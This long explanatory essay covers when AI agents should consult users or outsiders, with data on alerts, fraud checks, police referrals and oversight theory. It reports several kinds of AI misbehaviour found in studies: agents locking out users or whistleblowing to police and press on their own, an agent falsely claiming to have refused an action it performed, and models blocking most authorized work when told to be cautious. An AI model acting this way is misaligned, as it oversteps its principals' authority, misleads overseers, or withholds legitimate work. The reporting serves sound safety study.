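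Many of those overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the primary care clinicians who dismissed alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about drug interactions that the software classed as very severe. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced about half of all alerts.

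Results vary too much for a general rule. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An alert can still be useful if it is often overridden. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covered 69 studies, and almost all of them found that alerts improved prescribing. A hospital may well think nine dismissed warnings are worth the trouble if the tenth prevents a serious bleed.

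An agent's designers face the same choice. The agent can tell the employee that the account is new and then do as the employee says, which takes seconds and will often change nothing. Or it can refuse to pay until the supplier confirms. Strom advised hospitals to reserve hard stops for cases with no alternative, such as when a pregnant patient is prescribed a drug that causes birth defects. A large payment that nobody can reverse seems a reasonable equivalent.

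### When few requests are wrong

Even a good checker can be mistaken in most of its objections to requests if the base rate, the share of all requests that are wrong, is low.

The more independent checker in the earlier invented example objected to 80% of wrong requests and 10% of right ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 requests.

| Share of requests that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are justified |
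|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The checker is equally skilled in every row. As errors become rarer, it has fewer to catch but raises almost as many false alarms, because the number of correct requests hardly changes. At the lowest base rate, even a much better checker, one that catches 99% of errors and objects to only 1% of correct requests, would be wrong in about ten of every eleven objections.

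In the bottom row, the company deals with about 125 false alarms for each error it catches. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes to sort out, catching one error takes about 42 hours of work. A company would probably accept this to catch an error in a payment of 18,000, but not in a lunch order.

It can improve the odds by checking only the kinds of request in which errors are common. If 5% of payments to new accounts are wrong, the top row applies to those payments, however reliable the rest are. But the checker then never sees an error in a payment to a familiar account.

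### Suspicious payments in Britain

British banks and some other businesses must report suspected money laundering to the National Crime Agency. They filed 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, according to the agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*, and more than four-fifths came from the banking sector.

The National Crime Agency can't study every suspicious activity report it receives. Its *SARs Annual Report 2024* counts 872,048 reports for the previous year, and staff of its financial intelligence unit read and triaged fewer than 7% of them. The agency gives police forces access to most of the others, so a report the unit hasn't read isn't necessarily a false alarm. The British government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that reports helped the authorities deny suspects £230.4 million in the financial year ending 2023, or 36% of all the assets denied that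 year. These figures don't show how many of the original suspicions were right.

A small share of reports are more like an agent's question, because the bank asks for clearance before going ahead with a transaction. In 2023–24 the agency received 57,081 such requests and refused 2,881 (about 5%), 906 of which it later granted. Decisions took 3.11 days on average, and CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 2.8 days for the following year. So for every customer whose transaction the agency refused, about 19 others waited and were not refused. Some of those 19 may have been criminals too, since the agency needs evidence and an available investigator to act.

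The same annual report shows that refusals rose when banks asked for clearance less often. In January 2023, the threshold below which banks could operate an account without clearance rose from £250 to £1,000. Over the next financial year, requests fell by 23%, or about 17,000, yet refusals rose from 1,995 to 2,881. The total denied to suspects fell by 12%, to £240.1 million, which the National Crime Agency describes as no marked impact. The agency also credits better reports and better targeting by its own staff, so the higher threshold can't explain the whole result.

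### The checker's time and attention

An agent can send a question with almost no effort, but a person has to stop work to answer it. Suppose a company has 200 employees, and each employee's agent asks the accounts department three questions a day. If each answer takes five minutes, which is less time than the nurses in Sydney needed for a single drug check, the department spends 50 hours a day answering questions. That is full-time work for more than six people.

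Organizations sometimes give up useful checks for this reason. A cancer center in Halifax, Canada, used to re-examine tissue samples from every breast cancer patient diagnosed at another hospital. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, Price, Grunfeld and colleagues (2010) looked back at 93 of these reviews. In 10 of them (11%), cancer specialists agreed that the second report differed from the first in a way that could affect treatment. By the time the study appeared, the center had cut back full reviews because its pathologists had too much work.

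The reviews also made work for others. The two reports differed in some respect in 87 of the 93 cases, and someone had to decide which differences mattered. The specialists often disagreed about that too. A colleague who remarks that an invoice "looks a bit unusual" can likewise leave the employee with a new unanswered question.

People who are asked too often may stop reading carefully even when they have time left. Asking them less often can help, but only if the agents choose their questions well. Suppose an accountant receives 100 requests a day, 5 of them wrong. The accountant reads the first 20 carefully and catches 90% of the errors in them, then skims the rest and catches 30%. If the errors are spread evenly, the accountant catches about 2 of the 5. If the agents send only the 20 most doubtful requests, and those include 4 of the errors, the accountant catches 3.6 on average. But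 if the agents can't tell which requests are doubtful and send 20 at random, the accountant catches only 0.9.

Turan modeled this problem in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) for agents that edit files and run commands. Turan labeled 125 example actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and any action above a chosen score went to a reviewer.

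Turan used a formula to simulate the reviewer. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%. Turan then varied how many actions the reviewer saw.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to refer | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if the reviewer sees everything |
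|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Every number in the table is simulated, and so is the fatigue curve the numbers are based on. The risk scores came from a real model, but no human reviewer took part. The study's reviewers, who agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, were three personas simulated by a language model.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as they go on. With a tireless reviewer, the safest policy would be to refer everything. The examples were also unusually dangerous, since 83 of the 125 needed approval or a refusal, and the formula doesn't allow for the reviewer resting. So a company shouldn't rely on this model to set its agents' referral rate at 64%.

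In Yan's short experiment on real people, those who got the most prompts refused the most overreach. But fatigue may still set in after fifty prompts, or after a month of requests that were nearly all fine. A company could plant errors to check whether its own reviewers miss more late in the day.

### What the question gives away

Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear Thursday afternoon for an interview at another company. The agent, unsure whether the employee may take the time off, asks the manager. Whatever the manager answers, the manager now knows about the interview. The agent can't undo that disclosure, whereas it could send a mistakenly held payment the next day.

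People connected with the task are often the worst people to tell. A spouse or a manager may understand a request better than a stranger would, but the user is also most likely to be keeping something from them. The joint owner of a bank account may have a right to know about a large withdrawal, but if the money is for advice about leaving a violent marriage, calling the joint owner could put the user in danger.

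Asking the supplier about its account reveals much less private information. The supplier learns little more from "Which account should we pay?" than that the company means to pay. The agent can leave out who asked and what it suspects, because the supplier can answer without knowing either. The agent has to reveal more when it asks a colleague what the employee really wants, since the colleague needs the background to make even a poor guess. In the invoice case, then, the agent has to disclose least to the most independent source.

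The loss of privacy is harder to justify when few requests are wrong. If 1% of requests are wrong and an agent refers every request to a third party, 99 of every 100 users whose business it shares have asked for nothing wrong. A false alarm does further harm by making the third party suspect the user.

How much users mind their agent asking someone else probably depends on what they expected. An employee who spends a company's money knows the accounts department will see the payment, and can't reasonably object when it does. Someone who uses a personal agent to manage their health or debts has had no such warning, and has a much stronger claim to be asked first.

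### Users who stop telling the agent things

A user who learns that the agent consults other people may tell it less. The employee with the interview might write "dentist" next time. A check meant to protect the user's intent would then have made that intent harder for the agent to learn. Users can also learn which answers avoid a check. In Strom's trial, a prescriber in a hurry could in principle have entered the exempt reason for a patient it didn't fit.

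Others may do sensitive tasks by hand, or move to an agent that asks nobody. How many errors then get through depends on who leaves. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, the checker lets 10 of the 50 errors through. Suppose users take 300 of those requests elsewhere, where nobody checks them. If the people who leave mostly want privacy, and only 3 of their requests are wrong, the total number of errors that get through is about 12. If 30 of the 300 are wrong, because people with something to hide are more likely to leave, the total is 34.

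How many users would behave in either way is an open question. Experiments on agents' questions have mostly used simulated users or volunteers with made-up tasks, and neither group has a manager to hide anything from.

Consultation can also reassure people, as it did most of the women in the Latin American cesarean trial who knew that a second doctor had been consulted. But that doctor's job was to look after them, and a user who learns that an agent has been talking to their boss is in a quite different position.

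### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

Each person the agent consults may take a little less care because others are involved, as some of the nurses did. A clerk who reports a suspicious payment may feel that the authorities are now dealing with it, even though they have several hundred thousand other reports. There are no figures on how often bank staff think this way, but the system makes it an easy mistake.

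The third party may also become too cautious. If the company blames an accountant for approving a forged invoice but never for holding up a genuine one, the accountant has good reason to object whenever there is any doubt. The company then gets more false alarms, and its employees have more reason to stop using the agent.

A narrow question reduces both problems. If the agent asks the accountant "Are you happy with this payment?", the accountant has to guess what the others have checked. The agent can instead have the accountant call the supplier on the number in last year's contract and ask which account it uses, a check that nobody else is doing.

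## When may an agent contact outsiders without the user's agreement?

Calling the supplier about its bank account is part of the job the employee gave the agent, but reporting the employee to the police as a possible thief is outside that job. The employee never agreed to such a report, and asking for permission first would warn a guilty employee.

Whether an agent may contact outsiders depends largely on who makes that decision. A user may name someone in advance and agree that the system can alert that person. The company that runs the AI may have staff read a conversation and then report it. Or the agent may send a report itself, without anyone's approval. OpenAI already lets users name contacts and makes police reports after human review, but OpenAI and Anthropic have told their models not to report people on their own initiative.

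### A contact the user has named

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, added in May 2026, for users who may be at risk of suicide. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later finds signs of serious danger in a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that the subject came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes nothing from the conversation.

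According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the contact isn't notified unless the user has first seen a warning. The user can also remove the contact at any time.

Having the user name a contact in advance avoids much of the harm that consulting a third party can do, because the user has picked the person and knows roughly what that person will be told. The user also makes the choice before the crisis, when they are probably thinking more clearly. But a user who doesn't want help can delete the contact first.

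A bigger problem is that many users don't know the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter's editor, to several other users she asked, or to a colleague who opened a new account. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after she contradicted it. She was using the voice version, where the feature doesn't yet work. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to distressed users who type.

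Setting up a contact seems easy enough for people who find the feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who tried it, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome that belief. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI describes adoption as good but has given no numbers, so outsiders don't know how many of those people have a contact.

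Since 2018, Rule 4512 of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, has required firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. The customer can decline, and a contact who is named gains no power over the account. The firm may speak to the contact about possible financial exploitation, or to check the customer's health or contact details.

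A second rule, 2165, lets a firm hold back a payment if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm has to review the case at once and tell the customer and the trusted contact within two business days. It can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation, which matters because the trusted contact may be the one taking the money. A 2022 amendment also lets firms hold trades. A hold can last 15 business days, then 10 more if the review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if the firm has reported the matter to a state authority or a court.

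The hold helps customers who would sincerely confirm a fraudulent payment, like the deceived bank customer described earlier. It involves no public accusation, and the firm can lift it. But 55 business days is eleven weeks, a long time for a customer who was right about the payment to wait for their own money. The rule also doesn't cover a healthy 50-year-old who believes the same fraudster.

An agent that handles someone's personal finances could work similarly. The user might tell it to call their sister before sending more than 5,000 to a new account. If a fraudster later persuades the user that such a payment is urgent and secret, the agent can still call the sister, because the user agreed to the call beforehand. The sister hasn't heard the fraudster's story, so she may also be a fairly independent check.

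### Reports to the police by the company

Most people who plan to hurt someone won't nominate a contact to be told about it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that doesn't depend on one. Automated tools flag a conversation or an account, and trained reviewers read it in context, including any pattern over time. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a date.

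OpenAI applied stricter criteria in June 2025, when its systems flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Its staff banned the account but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people and then herself. Global News reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police learned of the account only after the shooting.

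In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. The company had since relaxed its criteria and would refer the same account today. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker was publicly named. Banning users without reporting them may therefore just lead them to continue on accounts the company doesn't know about.

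It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack, though commentators often cite the case as an example of the harm that not reporting can cause, and they may well be right. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had once seized guns there. American prosecutors say that she discussed preparations with an alleged accomplice from November 2025, five months after the ban. A report in June might have shown only that a troubled teenager the police had already met was describing violent scenes to a chatbot.

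But a report might have changed what the police did about the guns. They returned the seized weapons to their lawful owner, about a month before the attack according to a relative. Whether this made a difference is disputed. In February the police said they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but a court filing reported in November alleges that they had returned a gun later used in the shooting. Even a weak report could have helped officers decide whether to let guns back into that house.

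British Columbia is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company's safety team recommended contacting the police and that its leaders overruled the team. If so, the detection system and the reviewers both worked, and the failure was the leaders' decision. Human review can stop good reports as well as bad ones.

### What 200 referrals can tell us

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. In its letter to the Canadian minister, OpenAI mentioned having hundreds of millions of users, so it reported at most one or two users in a million.

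Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI's announcement didn't name the countries or agencies involved, or give the number of arrests, the number of specific threats or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without these, a reader can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI could have missed a thousand dangerous people, or most of the 200 could have been writing fiction. Because real attackers are so rare, it's especially important to know what share of the referrals were justified.

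OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

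If those dates are right, the arrest took place around 20 June, so the referral behind it can't be one of the 200. The case is also unresolved. The arrest may have prevented a murder, or an innocent man may have been held for nearly two months. The missing replies could help show which, because a violent sentence can mean something different if ChatGPT had just asked for the next scene of a story.

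OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation and 28 emergency government requests for data for January to June 2026. The number of violence referrals, and how many of them police found to be baseless, would be more informative than a few successful examples.

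Canadians have disagreed about what to require. In March the AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged over the past year, according to Osman (2026). Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favored openness about companies' practices over more reports to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* found other experts wary of a new reporting law. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy law clinic, sees a gap in the rules on what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behavior. It mentions talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Such experts would have no commercial reason to stay quiet, but they would read the same text as OpenAI's reviewers and could misread it in the same way.

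More reporting would also require more people to review messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If a law punished only missed reports, a team like that would have good reason to forward messages it hadn't had time to assess.

Alerts can go to parents as well as the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A parent can act on a vague worry when a police officer can't, for instance by locking up a gun. But a parent may also be in danger. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother and half-brother first.

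### When agents report people unprompted

An agent that can send email could skip the reviewers and contact outsiders directly. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to the press and the police during tests. The testers had given it staged evidence of serious wrongdoing, powerful tools and an instruction to act boldly.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied this behavior more systematically. The experimenters gave agents ordinary tasks in invented workplaces where the documents revealed misconduct, and recorded whether the agents told anyone without being asked. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported less often when the task was more complex, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. They reported much more often when their instructions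 included a line encouraging them to act morally.

These findings are worrying even to someone who wants agents to report crimes, because none of those influences is related to how serious the misconduct is or how good the evidence is. A company might tell its agent to "act with integrity" because that sounds nice, and so make the agent more likely to report an employee.

The results don't show how often an agent would email a regulator. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the study's definition of whistleblowing, which includes messaging a company's own compliance team and even saving incriminating emails in an unapproved folder. Many employers would be glad to have an agent alert their compliance team. The misconduct was also real within the fictional scenarios, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would accuse innocent people. The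 models tested are now more than a year old.

### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to treat unauthorized whistleblowing as basically ruled out for now. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an appropriate outsider could in principle be justified once Claude had exhausted the other options, and that a conscientious human professional might do it. It still objects because it thinks Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI.

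Claude may still object, decline to take part, or ask for authorization to go further. It may also report through a channel that someone with the authority to do so has opened to it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a similar rule for a different reason. The versions from late 2025 forbid a model to pursue goals beyond those its instructions entail, including enforcing law or morality on its own account through, for example, whistleblowing or vigilantism. The same passage rules out self-preservation and gathering resources as goals. OpenAI is concerned that a model with its own aims, even good ones, is harder for people to control. It is less concerned that the model will misread the evidence.

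These arguments would lead to different rules in the future. If the problem is poor judgment, better models and institutions should eventually solve it. But a wiser model would still need permission if the problem is that it acts on goals nobody gave it.

Either rule leaves the agent with options when it suspects that the employee is stealing from the company. It can refuse to make the payment and say why. If the company provided the agent and told it to report suspected fraud to the finance director, it can do that too, even if the employee objects. The company has authority over the agent and the money, so the director isn't an outsider. An employee's personal agent has fewer options, because the company has given it no instructions and these rules wouldn't let it write to the company.

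### An official channel for machines

Slavkovik and colleagues think a duty of silence goes too far. AI systems can detect things their users can't, including what the companies that made them are doing. One of their examples is the cookie banner. Studies have found websites collecting data from people who had refused consent. A reporting function in the consent software could detect this and report it to the software's producer. If nothing changed, it could report to an auditor, and finally to users and regulators.

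They want such reports to follow rules, and warn against "random snitching". Their design has three levels: the producer's compliance office, an independent auditor and a regulator. A report normally starts with the compliance office and moves up if that office fails to act in time, though urgent cases can start higher. Someone checks that the agent had legitimate access to the information, that the report alleges real wrongdoing, and that its claim is coherent and doesn't contradict reliable evidence. The agent is identified by a pseudonym that only designated investigators can trace. Disclosing confidential information outside this process counts as a breach.

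The mechanism covers only reports about the producer. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users as exceptions to confidentiality, like those that apply to doctors, and favor very strong privacy at home. They cite earlier work on two cases, one in which a smart speaker overhears a terrorist plot and one in which a smart house detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. Most people would probably want the speaker to alert someone but not want the house to call the police. Slavkovik and colleagues want governments to decide when devices may report their users, so that device makers don't make that decision unnoticed.

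Starting with the producer makes sense because a company has more power than its users and less claim to privacy. But the producer builds the agent and can modify it. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that companies have little reason to install a function that reports them, and that attackers could exploit it to extract secrets. Companies would probably build it only if a law required it. It is also unclear whether the European Union's whistleblower protections cover a programmer who delegates the reporting to a machine.

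### Four objections

An agent might accuse people who have done nothing wrong. *Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then noticed that the simulation was still charging its two-dollar daily fee. The model took this for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Newer models are much better at such tasks, but they also have access to real email accounts.

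Evidence can also be staged. The forger who sent the invoice could add a few emails that make the employee look like an accomplice. The screening that Slavkovik and colleagues propose might not catch this, because a careful forgery is coherent and consistent with the rest of the file. Developers also stage crimes to test their models. An agent that mistakes a test for reality could report an invented crime to real authorities, while one that has learned to suspect tests might ignore a genuine crime.

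The loss of confidentiality affects honest users and also people trying to put something right. Someone who has filed a false tax return may leave it uncorrected if the agent they would have asked for help might report them. Lawyers have a duty of confidentiality partly for this reason, and clients can learn its narrow exceptions in advance. Users have no similar way to predict whether an agent will report them if its decision depends on how many tools it has been given.

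Reporting would also give agents power that individual whistleblowers don't have. An employee who misreads a document makes one false accusation, but copies of the same model work for millions of people and may all make the same mistake. The authorities could then receive hundreds of matching reports and take them for independent evidence. The company that trains the model would also influence which offenses get reported across a whole country, and a government could press it to add others.

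An agent's silence can still allow harm. Where a company's staff can review conversations, they may catch some of what the agent isn't allowed to report. But people can also download a model and run it on their own computers, where no reviewer will see what they ask it to do.

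## How should an agent decide whom to ask?

Many times a day, usually over matters unrelated to crime, an agent has to choose between acting, asking the user and asking somebody else. It can choose by comparing the downsides of each option. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the basic rule that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce losses by more than the expert's fee. To apply the rule, an agent needs to know how much harm a wrong action would do, how likely each person is to catch the error, and how much of a burden asking them would be.

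### When a third party is worth the money

In the invented example of 1,000 payment requests, 50 of them wrong, the more independent checker caught 35 more errors than the user and raised 76 more false alarms. Suppose asking the checker costs £10 more per request than asking the user, and each false alarm costs £20 to sort out. The company then pays an extra £10,000 for the questions and £1,520 for the false alarms, a total of £11,520, or about £329 for each additional error caught. The checker is worth the money only if a wrong payment costs more than this amount.

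The general formula, with every quantity measured per request, is:

threshold = (extra cost of asking + extra false alarms × cost of each) / extra errors caught

Most of the £329 threshold comes from the cost of asking, so a cheaper check would lower it. If looking up the answer in a reliable record cost £1 more than asking the user and had the same detection rates, the threshold would fall to £72.

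The company can also refer fewer requests. Suppose the agent can pick out the 200 riskiest requests, such as payments to new accounts, and that these contain 40 of the 50 errors.

| Requests sent to the checker | Extra errors caught | Extra cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 35 | £11,520 | £329 |
| The riskiest 200 | 28 | £2,256 | £81 |
| The other 800 | 7 | £9,264 | £1,323 |

If a wrong payment costs £500, referring every request saves the company £5,980 compared with asking only users. Referring only the riskiest 200 saves £11,744, because checking the other 800 costs more than the losses it prevents. The larger saving depends on how well the agent can recognize risk. If it picked 200 requests at random, the break-even cost of a wrong payment would still be £329.

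A company rarely knows these rates, and an agent that asks only users never learns how the supplier would have answered. The company could send a random sample of requests to both the user and the supplier and compare their answers. The formula leaves out how much privacy is lost by asking, so the company has to judge that separately.

### How reliable is this person on this question?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler threshold. An agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is greater than the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 25%.

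Their rule assumes that the person asked is always right, which is reasonable for a question like "Which invoice did you mean?" *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for an unreliable reviewer by replacing the 1 with the reviewer's chance of being right. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the agent has no further work to do, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%.

The agent needs a separate estimate of a person's reliability for each kind of doubt. An employee may be almost perfectly reliable about which invoice they want paid but approve a new bank account whether or not it is genuine. About the account, they will be right exactly as often as an agent that pays without asking, so even a quick question wastes time.

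The one exception is when the agent needs permission. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive information value if the answer can't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its possible actions. A manager's "yes" may be worth asking for even if it tells the agent nothing new about the bank account, because it authorizes the agent to act.

### A source for each doubt

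The five doubts about the invoice therefore call for different sources.

| Doubt | Source | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | The user | Ask "Which invoice do you want paid?" |
| Whether the facts are right | A record, or someone with first-hand knowledge | Call the supplier on the number in last year's contract |
| Whether the user has the authority | Whoever holds it | Check the spending rules or ask the manager |
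| How the action affects others | The people affected | Ask the supplier whether a late payment would cause problems |
| Whether the user is honest | Usually nobody | Check the facts, or decline |

The agent should also ask the employee first. If the employee says they meant the April invoice, which goes to the supplier's usual account, the agent doesn't need to call anyone about the March one.

Sometimes the agent should choose whom to ask and which record to show them together. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) shows that an expert who would do worse than others unaided can become the best choice when given the right advice. For example, a junior clerk with last year's contract may judge the account better than a fraud specialist who has only the email.

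Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, similarly match the agent's response to what is missing. When a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it. When the agent can't confirm a fact, it makes one limited check and hands the matter to a person if doubt remains. When nobody has approved a high-impact step, it states the consequences and requests approval. Requesting approval works if the user has the authority to give it. An employee with a £10,000 limit can't authorise an £18,000 payment, even by explicitly approving it.

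### If the user may be lying

A thief will give whatever answer gets the payment through, and can learn from a pointed question what to prepare for next time. The agent should first check whether a fact would settle the matter. If the agent calls the supplier on a known number and the supplier confirms the new account, the agent no longer has to decide whether the employee was honest about it.

If no such fact is available, declining is often better than asking another question. The agent can say, "I can't pay this account, but the accounts department can look at it." This doesn't require the agent to prove theft or tell anyone about its suspicion, so it avoids the unauthorized reporting that developers have told their models not to do.

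Because thieves are rare, even a careful agent that declines doubtful payments will probably turn away more honest people than thieves. It should therefore decline only the payment it doubts and carry on with the employee's other work. It should also tell the employee why it declined, though it may leave out details that would help a thief.

### Acting, holding or refusing

Asking is only one way to deal with doubt. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new account is false, and the company can't recover money sent to a false account. In an earlier invented example, the employee caught 2 of 25 false accounts and the supplier caught 24. Assume asking the employee costs £1, holding the payment to call the supplier costs £30, and refusing costs £200 in late fees and extra work. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, ignoring false alarms.

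| Choice | £18,000 payment | £500 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | £900 | £25 |
| Ask the employee | £829 | £24 |
| Hold the payment and call the supplier | £66 | £31 |
| Refuse | £200 | £200 |

A short delay costs far less than the alternatives for the large payment, but for the small one, the call costs more than it saves. Refusal looks safe in both columns only because the table assumes nobody then makes the payment by hand, which an employee who believes the forged email may do.

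If an action is easy to undo, the agent may do better to act without asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting immediately. On simulated cooking tasks, the agent satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions asked about five times as many questions, but satisfied only 44%.

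When simulated users in a separate question-answering test could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the agent asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. But these users knew what they had meant and could recognize a wrong answer. An employee won't correct a payment to a forged account until the real supplier complains, and by then the money may be gone.

### Do agents know when to stop?

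A decision rule is of little use if the agent doesn't notice a reason to hesitate. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The second task in each pair was identical to the first except for one change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or a failed tool. An agent passed only if it acted on the first and refused or asked for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

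The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models handled about 81% of the tasks they should do and 59% of those they should not. They did worst when two sources conflicted, such as an invoice and a supplier file that list different accounts, and passed only 28% of those pairs.

The models refused about as often when a task would change something as when it only required a report. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. In roughly one in ten of the tasks where they should have left things unchanged, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 carried out the action and then claimed to have refused. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but better task performance didn't reliably bring better restraint across the generations in the study.

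Telling a model to be careful can stop it from doing most authorized work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave seven models 120 hazardous requests and 24 properly authorized ones. With written instructions to pause when in doubt, GPT-4o blocked 83% of the hazardous requests, up from 53%, but the share of authorized requests it carried out fell from 79% to 4%. A separate check that ran before each action blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous requests across the seven models and let 75 to 92% of authorized ones through. Because there were only 24 authorized requests, each one changes the authorized percentage by about four points.

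DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models also differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let each act on it or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini how bad an error was compared with a question, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. A company should therefore tell the model how bad an error is compared with a question, rather than assume that its default threshold is sensible.

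### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the more basic question of why a machine would let a person overrule it at all. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The action is worth *U* to the human, and stopping is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U*.

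The gain from waiting is the average value when the human decides, minus the better of acting at once and switching off:

gain = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs about *U*, and π(*U*) is the chance that the human allows an action worth *U*. A perfectly rational human allows the action whenever *U* is positive and stops it whenever *U* is negative. Waiting is then never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

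For example, suppose a payment has a 90% chance of being worth £100 to the company and a 10% chance of losing it £500. Paying at once is worth £40 on average. The next table shows what happens if the agent lets the user or the checker decide instead, using their approval rates from the 1,000-request example.

| Who decides | Allows good payments | Allows bad payments | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
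| A perfect judge | 100% | 0% | £90 |
| The checker | 90% | 20% | £71 |
| The user | 98% | 90% | £43.20 |
| Someone who flips a coin | 50% | 50% | £20 |

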